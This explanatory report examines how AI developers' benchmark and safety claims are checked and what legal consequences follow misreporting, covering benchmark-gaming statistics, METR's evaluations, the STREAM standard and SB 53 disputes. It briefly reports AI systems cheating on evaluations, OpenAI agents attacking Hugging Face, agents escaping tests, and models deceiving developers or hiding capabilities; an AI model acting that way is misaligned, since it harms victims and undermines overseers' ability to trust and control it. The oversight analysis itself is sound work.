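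Even if Epoch AI's score matched the developer's exactly, some kinds of misreporting would go undetected. If the answers had leaked into a model's training data, both scores would be inflated. The study also covers only one benchmark, and a developer can report one score accurately while misleading readers about another. Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was reasonably close to Epoch AI's, but its Arena score came from a different model.

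### A search for gaming across benchmarks

A statistical analysis can look for inflation on many benchmarks without rerunning any of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software then finds the values that best fit 1,324 recorded scores.

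If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or mainly publish scores from benchmarks where their models do well, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. Older benchmarks tend to be easier and more widely reported, so they kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left 9 optimized-for benchmarks and 10 others. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group and repeated the calculation using different benchmarks to fix the scale.

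On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers had reported. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so this difference equals between two and three months of progress. For a model that scores about 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, it adds about 3 percentage points.

The researchers tested whether chance could explain the difference by dividing the benchmarks at random 100 times for each benchmark that fixed the scale. The p-values, which give the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

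With only 19 benchmarks, the test would probably have missed a modest effect, and the small difference it found was in the direction that gaming would produce. The method also averages over all eight developers, so it could easily miss gaming if only one of them inflated its scores. A benchmark counts as "optimized-for" even if only one developer mentioned it once, and a developer may train its models on a benchmark without ever advertising a score. Both problems make the two groups of benchmarks more alike, which would hide some gaming.

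Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study, and two of its five authors worked there. The researchers published their code, so others can check the calculation. The result is evidence against very large, widespread gaming of newer benchmarks, and the GPQA comparison is evidence against exaggerated scores on one older benchmark.

### Most scores have only one source

These two results are compatible with the audit by Reuel and colleagues, which measured something different. In that audit, scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 groups with several reporters (51.9%).

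Epoch AI ran every model itself under controlled conditions and allowed for noise, while the audit compared published scores from different setups without allowing for noise. If two honest testers' scores have independent standard errors of 3 points, they will differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time, even with identical methods. None of Epoch AI's eight differences reached 5 points.

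The audit also counted disagreements in either direction and between any organisations, so two universities that disagreed about a model would add to the 51.9% even if its developer had reported nothing.

The figure also depends heavily on what one counts. Among all pairs of model and benchmark for which more than one party had reported a result, only 7.2% had a difference above the threshold, presumably because many of those pairs have no two scores on exactly the same measure. A writer could therefore alarm or reassure readers by choosing whether to quote the 51.9% or the 7.2%.

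More troubling, only one party had reported 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs, so fewer than 1,000 could be compared at all. Epoch AI checked eight scores on a famous, widely run benchmark, where a developer who exaggerated would be taking an obvious risk. Readers can't infer from those eight that scores on obscure benchmarks are equally accurate.

Outsiders cover some subjects less than others. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agent scores are also hard to check, because they can depend on the harness, the tools and the time limit. No agent result in the database included a description of the plan and limits its tester had used.

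### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

An *independent evaluator*, a body other than the developer that takes its own measurements of the system, could fill some of these gaps. But to get more access than the public has, an evaluator usually has to accept the developer's terms.

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's unedited written reasoning and a version METR calls "railfree", apparently without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety practices and described incidents inside the company. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

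METR considers the review reasonable because developers will share technical secrets only if they can stop an evaluator from publishing them by accident. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not try to change the conclusions, and it says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone. It could also freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. METR thinks trying such evaluations now is better than waiting for a formal system of oversight.

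The report itself contains good evidence for this defence. OpenAI let METR publish its finding on how much the model had cheated, even though that finding must have been unwelcome.

OpenAI's right to block publication still makes some of METR's reassuring conclusions less informative. METR judged that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, partly because of scores that OpenAI had shared privately. If those scores had pointed to a dangerous leap in ability, OpenAI could have kept METR from saying so. The results on cheating are less affected because other evaluators can now test the released model.

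An evaluator may also avoid offending a developer whose cooperation it will need for the next model. Nothing in METR's report suggests this happened, but a reader could not tell from the report if it had.

METR has described the limits of such work for years. It said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had no right to tell outsiders what it found and lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Its access has since grown. When it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, METR received the full report and a draft internal critique, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

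The scope of a review can restrict an evaluator as much as confidentiality does. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anybody can download, OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope. METR made 17 recommendations, but its silence on other subjects does not imply approval.

When an evaluator lists what it removed, readers at least know what kind of material is missing. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions, but readers still have to trust him on that.

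Payment can create a similar conflict. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that some evaluators work for the developers they test or sell them other services. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions on access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. Audit firms had a comparable conflict before Andersen's collapse, because a company's managers chose its auditor and could replace it.

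### What would make a figure checkable

An outsider can't repeat a test without knowing what the developer did. The STREAM standard lists 28 things to report about a test of a model's chemical or biological abilities. The most useful ones for checking a score are the exact version of the model, the number and type of questions, the scoring method, the prompts and tools, the number of runs, and the uncertainty in the score. Others help readers interpret the score, such as how well human experts did and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

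In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, which predate STREAM, because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 8 were fully met by at least one report and another 8 were partly met at best. No report met the other 7, which included giving a sample question and fully describing how the testers had got the best performance from the model.

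A missing explanation can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named its format, but a reader without SecureBio's scores would probably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, and in a safety test it is more dangerous to underestimate a model's ability than to overestimate it.

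All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and applying it requires judgement, so there was a risk of bias. They reduced this by having two people assess most of the tests separately and by inviting the companies to object. Meeting the standard also doesn't guarantee that a score is true, since a developer could describe an invented result in detail.

Disclosing test questions carries risks. Questions about biological weapons could help somebody build one, and publishing any test makes it easier for the answers to leak into training data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible by default but, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, says evaluators should withhold dangerous data and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out sensitive details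 if it says why and a third party confirms them. Readers would also learn a lot from one sample question with the dangerous parts removed, and publishing it wouldn't give away the test.

Keeping a test's questions private protects it from leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to judge its quality. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which AI companies, buyers and regulators respond to benchmark scores. Hiding the questions and their weights brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further apart on a few. The simulation is weak evidence about real benchmarks because the researchers chose the market's rules, and they treat the results as hypotheses.

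Paperwork also takes effort, and Reuel and colleagues observe that developers have not widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. The researchers' own system therefore extracts most of its information from existing sources, but it can't extract what nobody wrote down. For the typical benchmark in their database, only 10.7% of the desired information was available, and no benchmark had a link to a plan that the tester had registered in advance. Such a plan would be the best protection against selective reporting, but it would also commit a developer to publishing scores it might later want to withhold.

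Most of the information needed to repeat a test is easy to provide, because the developer must already have it. The model version, settings and number of runs would fit in a few lines beside each score. Outsiders would then need to rerun only some of the tests. If a developer had inflated 20 of its 200 published scores, an evaluator who reran 20 tests at random would have about an 89% chance of including at least one inflated score. The evaluator would recognise the inflation only if it was larger than the noise, so a developer that added 2 points to each score could still escape notice.

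## Legal tests, penalties and other consequences

When an outsider shows that a company's performance figure was wrong, the consequences for the company depend largely on whom it gave the figure to, what it knew and what evidence it had. A misreport does not always break the law. Some laws forbid making a claim without evidence, even if the claim turns out to be accurate.

### Five questions about a claim

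Courts and regulators may ask whether a claim was specific, material, and false or misleading. They may also ask what the company knew and what evidence it had at the time.

Courts dismiss vague praise as *puffery*, but they may treat a claim as specific even if it contains no number. Upstart, an online lender, said that its AI had a "significant advantage" over FICO, the standard US credit score, and could respond "very dynamically" to changes in the economy. Christie and Manningham (2026), in *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation*, report that a court let investors sue over both statements, partly because the investors had alleged that the model lacked these "verifiable advantages". Another court allowed a suit against Opendoor, a company that buys and sells houses and had said its pricing algorithm adjusted quickly to the market. Investors alleged that it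 could not do so and that the company relied on people instead.

Christie and Manningham, who represent investors, treat both cases as proven exaggeration. But the courts ruled before trial, when judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The rulings show that claims of this kind are specific enough to test in court, but not that the claims were false.

A company can be liable for a half-truth as well as for a false statement, but silence is usually safer. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, where the company said nothing on the subject. They can sue if a missing fact made something the company did say misleading. Under that rule, a developer does not defraud investors merely by publishing no safety results, but it may do so by publishing only the tests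 its model passed.

A fact is *material* if it is important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable investor, buyer or regulator. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), which concerned reports that a cold remedy had destroyed people's sense of smell, the Supreme Court refused to require statistical significance for materiality. A company therefore can't assume that a few reports of failure are immaterial just because chance could explain them. Investors' own accounts can also be evidence of materiality. In 2024 the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, with lying about its customers, revenue and technology. Rhinesmith, Marcus and Schaedler's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* quotes the SEC as saying that investors "considered the state of Joonko's technology important" when deciding whether to invest.

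US laws differ most in how they treat the company's knowledge and its evidence.

### One claim, three audiences

Suppose the maker of Larkspur, the invented program that flags possible melanomas, claims that it "catches 95% of melanomas in family doctors' clinics". The claim appears in a presentation to investors, on the maker's sales page and in an application to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The program actually catches 70% in those clinics. Among 20 patients with melanoma, doctors would expect it to miss one case, but it would miss six.

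The claim is specific, false and almost certainly material to all three audiences. Whether it is unlawful depends on how the maker arrived at it. The last row of the table describes a case with one fact changed, in which the program does catch 95%.

| What lay behind the "95%" | Investors: securities fraud | Customers: FTC Act | Regulator: crime of lying to a federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker had seen a clinic trial that found 70% | Probably fraud | Deceptive | Probably a crime |
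| It had tested only hospital photographs | Fraud if it was reckless | Deceptive | A crime only if it knew the statement was false |
| A careful clinic trial found 95%, but had a hidden flaw | Not fraud | Deceptive, because the claim is false | Not a crime |
| It invented the number, which happens to be right | Probably not fraud, unless it also claimed to have a test | Deceptive, because it had no evidence | Probably not a crime, unless it also reported a test |

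Securities fraud requires *scienter*, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness. The SEC can also bring some lesser charges for carelessness in selling shares. Private investors have a harder task because, in a class action, they must usually set out facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand the company's documents. If the 70% result exists only on the company's computers, investors may need an employee to leak it.

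Under the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission does not have to prove intent or find a buyer who lost money. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. That rule covers the invented claim in the last row that happened to be true, even though it does not count as a misreport.

Selling to clinics rather than consumers does not exempt the maker from liability. According to Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), the FTC brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025, and many of its recent cases concern claims made to other businesses. The FTC has also charged companies that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use. If a distributor copied the 95% figure from the maker's brochure, both could be liable.

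The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deception and has to settle for an order, as it did with Workado over its detector of AI-written text. A company that breaks an order can then be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

A person who knowingly and wilfully lies to a federal agency about a material fact can go to prison for up to five years. The lie only has to be capable of influencing the agency, so it counts even if an official spots it at once. Agencies also have their own reporting rules, some of which carry civil penalties without proof of intent. Cruise paid a civil penalty for failing to mention in its crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Such rules make omissions much easier to punish because they specify what a company has to disclose.

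### New rules for the largest AI developers

Legislators have recently added duties specific to AI. The most relevant are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | In force from | Statements covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
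| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general rule | August 2, 2025 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to requests from national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (the lower for small companies) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission, given intentionally or negligently | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

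California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, acts largely unsupervised in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evades human control. The law would probably cover a false assurance that a model can't help somebody make a biological weapon, but it would not normally cover an inflated score on a mathematics benchmark.

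The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section covers only those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to add this exemption and reduce the maximum penalty from $10 million.

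New York similarly scaled back its legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same good-faith exemption as SB 53 and gives private individuals no right to sue.

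New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's act doesn't protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may be the only people who know that a public assurance is false. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

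The EU's fines can be much larger because they rise with turnover. A developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million for misleading the Commission about a general-purpose model. But these fines apply to answers given to officials, so a false score on a launch page would lead to one only if the developer repeated it to an authority that had asked. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so authorities probably have fewer reasons to question the makers of those systems before then.

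California's reporting rule, SB 53, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Incident reports from developers are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders will see only anonymised totals, which the state must publish every year from 2027.

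In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Neither step changed the text of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

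### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the "High" rating should have triggered those safeguards.

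OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

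SB 53 separates whether OpenAI followed its framework from whether it made a misleading statement about following it. The good-faith exemption covers only statements. If a court decided that the framework did require the safeguards, the exemption might still protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, provided OpenAI had honestly misread the framework. The text of the law has no such exemption for failing to comply, though the court could consider the misreading when setting the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

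OpenAI's evidence on autonomy is also open to question. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world on tests of working alone. OpenAI was more cautious about hacking, and in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it rated the model "High" without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. On autonomy, it assumed the less worrying answer despite the uncertainty. Its tests may have justified treating the two risks differently, but the public can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

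The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

In September the Midas Project made a further allegation that is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. That answers part of the complaint, but according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control, so the missing tier in that category has no obvious substitute.

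### Wider suits and investigations

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, before California did. The state alleges that the two concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, suppressed internal warnings and falsely assured users that the product was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It also alleges that OpenAI played down ChatGPT's tendency to make dangerous errors. Florida seeks damages and an end to the practices.

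Only part of this suit concerns misreporting. It also alleges that OpenAI collected children's data without proper parental oversight, which could be wrong even if OpenAI had described the practice accurately. The state may have to overcome a puffery defence of the safety assurances, since "safe" has no fixed meaning. A statement that a particular safeguard stops conversations about self-harm would be easier to test. The claims in this suit and in California's later one are allegations.

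On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, in an inquiry opened that summer (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026)). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls it the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI agents escaping their tests, and notes that technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before. The investigation does not itself establish wrongdoing, and it may turn out to concern the products' risks more than what the companies said about them.

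Prosecutors sometimes describe a case as about AI when the alleged lies concern something else. In April 2026 they charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-based training software. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) explains that the indictment alleges ordinary accounting fraud, with fake customers and money sent out of the company and back to look like sales. The case therefore does not belong in a count of prosecutions for false claims about AI performance.

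### What companies lose besides fines

A company may lose far more from a damaged reputation than from a fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. The paper attributes 36 cents of the extra loss to expected legal penalties and $2.71 to reputation, meaning lower sales and worse terms from lenders and suppliers.

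The loss of reputation is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the estimated inflation and legal costs from the fall in the share price. If the inflation in a company's value was estimated at $100 million and its loss of reputation at $271 million, but the real inflation was $200 million, the loss of reputation was only $171 million. The estimate may also include the effects of bad news about the business itself, or of the disruption from replacing its managers.

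iLearningEngines shows how easily the causes can mix. Its shares fell by more than half after a research firm accused it of inventing customers. Prosecutors now say that at least 90% of its reported revenue was fake. If so, correcting the revenue could explain the entire fall without any loss of reputation.

The SEC also chose which cases to pursue, so the 585 were probably worse than average. They concern false financial accounts, which affect everything an investor believes about a company, whereas an inflated benchmark score may affect one product for a few months.

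Reputational losses also seem to depend on who was harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that British financial firms lost nearly nine times as much in reputation as in fines when they had harmed their customers or investors, but found no such loss when the victims were third parties. If the same holds for AI, a company will suffer a larger reputational loss if it misleads hospitals that buy its software than if its software harms third parties. Horizon's subpostmasters and the people Robodebt billed had no part in choosing those systems, and they had to rely on courts and public inquiries.

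The state collects the penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so they do not compensate victims. Anyone who lost money has to sue under another law, and by then the company may have no money left. iLearningEngines went bankrupt owing more than $50 million to hundreds of creditors, and Nate had shut down two years before the SEC sued its founder.

Patients are harder to compensate than investors. Larkspur missed six melanomas in 1,000 patients, when the claimed 95% would have led doctors to expect it to miss only one. Refunding the clinic would not compensate the five additional patients whose melanomas were missed. To win damages, a patient would usually have to show that the doctor relied on the program and that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome.

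Authorities or owners may also withdraw a product, as GM did with Cruise's taxis, though for commercial reasons. Withdrawing Larkspur would protect patients if doctors had been skipping their own examinations because they trusted the reported 95%. But if doctors working alone catch 60% of melanomas, a program that catches 70% could still help them, and correcting the figure might save more lives than withdrawing the program.

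### Would stricter liability make companies publish less?

Companies often argue that harsher penalties for wrong statements would leave the public with less information. The argument has four premises:

1. A company can't be sure that an honest statement will never look misleading to a court.
2. Stricter liability raises the cost of speaking but not the cost of silence.
3. Companies gain too little from publishing to accept the extra cost.
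4. Most of what they would withhold is accurate and useful.

If all four are true, stricter liability leaves readers worse informed.

Honest statements carry some risk, as the disagreement over OpenAI's framework shows. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a company may have to prove to a court that its statement was reasonable. In the LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one participant argues that even with this law, the safest course for a company is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

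High penalties for misreporting can make it expensive to publish safety results. Suppose a developer publishes 50 results and each has a 1% chance of drawing the maximum penalty. Its expected cost is $500,000 if the maximum is $1 million, and $5 million if it is the $10 million that California first considered. Legislators can also penalize developers for failing to publish. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required safety report faces the same maximum penalty as one that makes a misleading statement. This works only for information that the law requires, and most benchmark scores are voluntary, so a developer can stop publishing them without penalty.

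Companies may also gain more from publishing than the argument assumes, because buyers can treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose four programs catch 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of melanomas, and buyers know that every maker has tested its own. The maker of the best program publishes its result. Buyers then expect an average of about 77% from the other three, so the maker of the 90% program gains by publishing too. They then expect 70% from the last two, so the maker of the 80% program publishes as well. Only the maker of the 60% program stays silent, and buyers can infer that its program is the worst. This only works if buyers trust the published figures, which penalties for lying encourage. In practice it works poorly for AI models, because developers advertise such different sets of benchmarks that buyers can't tell whether a missing score is bad or was never measured.

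Research on company forecasts gives the argument some support. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress gave them extra legal protection in 1995. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies gave investors less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. But liability probably discourages honest test scores less than honest forecasts, because a developer can check a score before publishing it, while even a careful forecast can prove wrong.

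The weakest premise is that companies would mostly withhold useful information. A false statement is more likely to bring a penalty than a true one, so companies have more reason to drop false claims. Suppose companies publish 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and a stricter law leads them to drop 15 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones. Readers then see 77 claims, and the share that is false falls from 20% to about 6%. Whether readers are better off depends on the value of the 8 true claims they lost. They could be worse off if one was a warning that a model can help people make weapons.

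SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises developers for breaking safety frameworks they write themselves. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for loss of control. New York's act goes a little further than California's by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Legislators could also prescribe a minimum set of tests and results to publish, so that a company could not lower its legal risk by making its promises vaguer.
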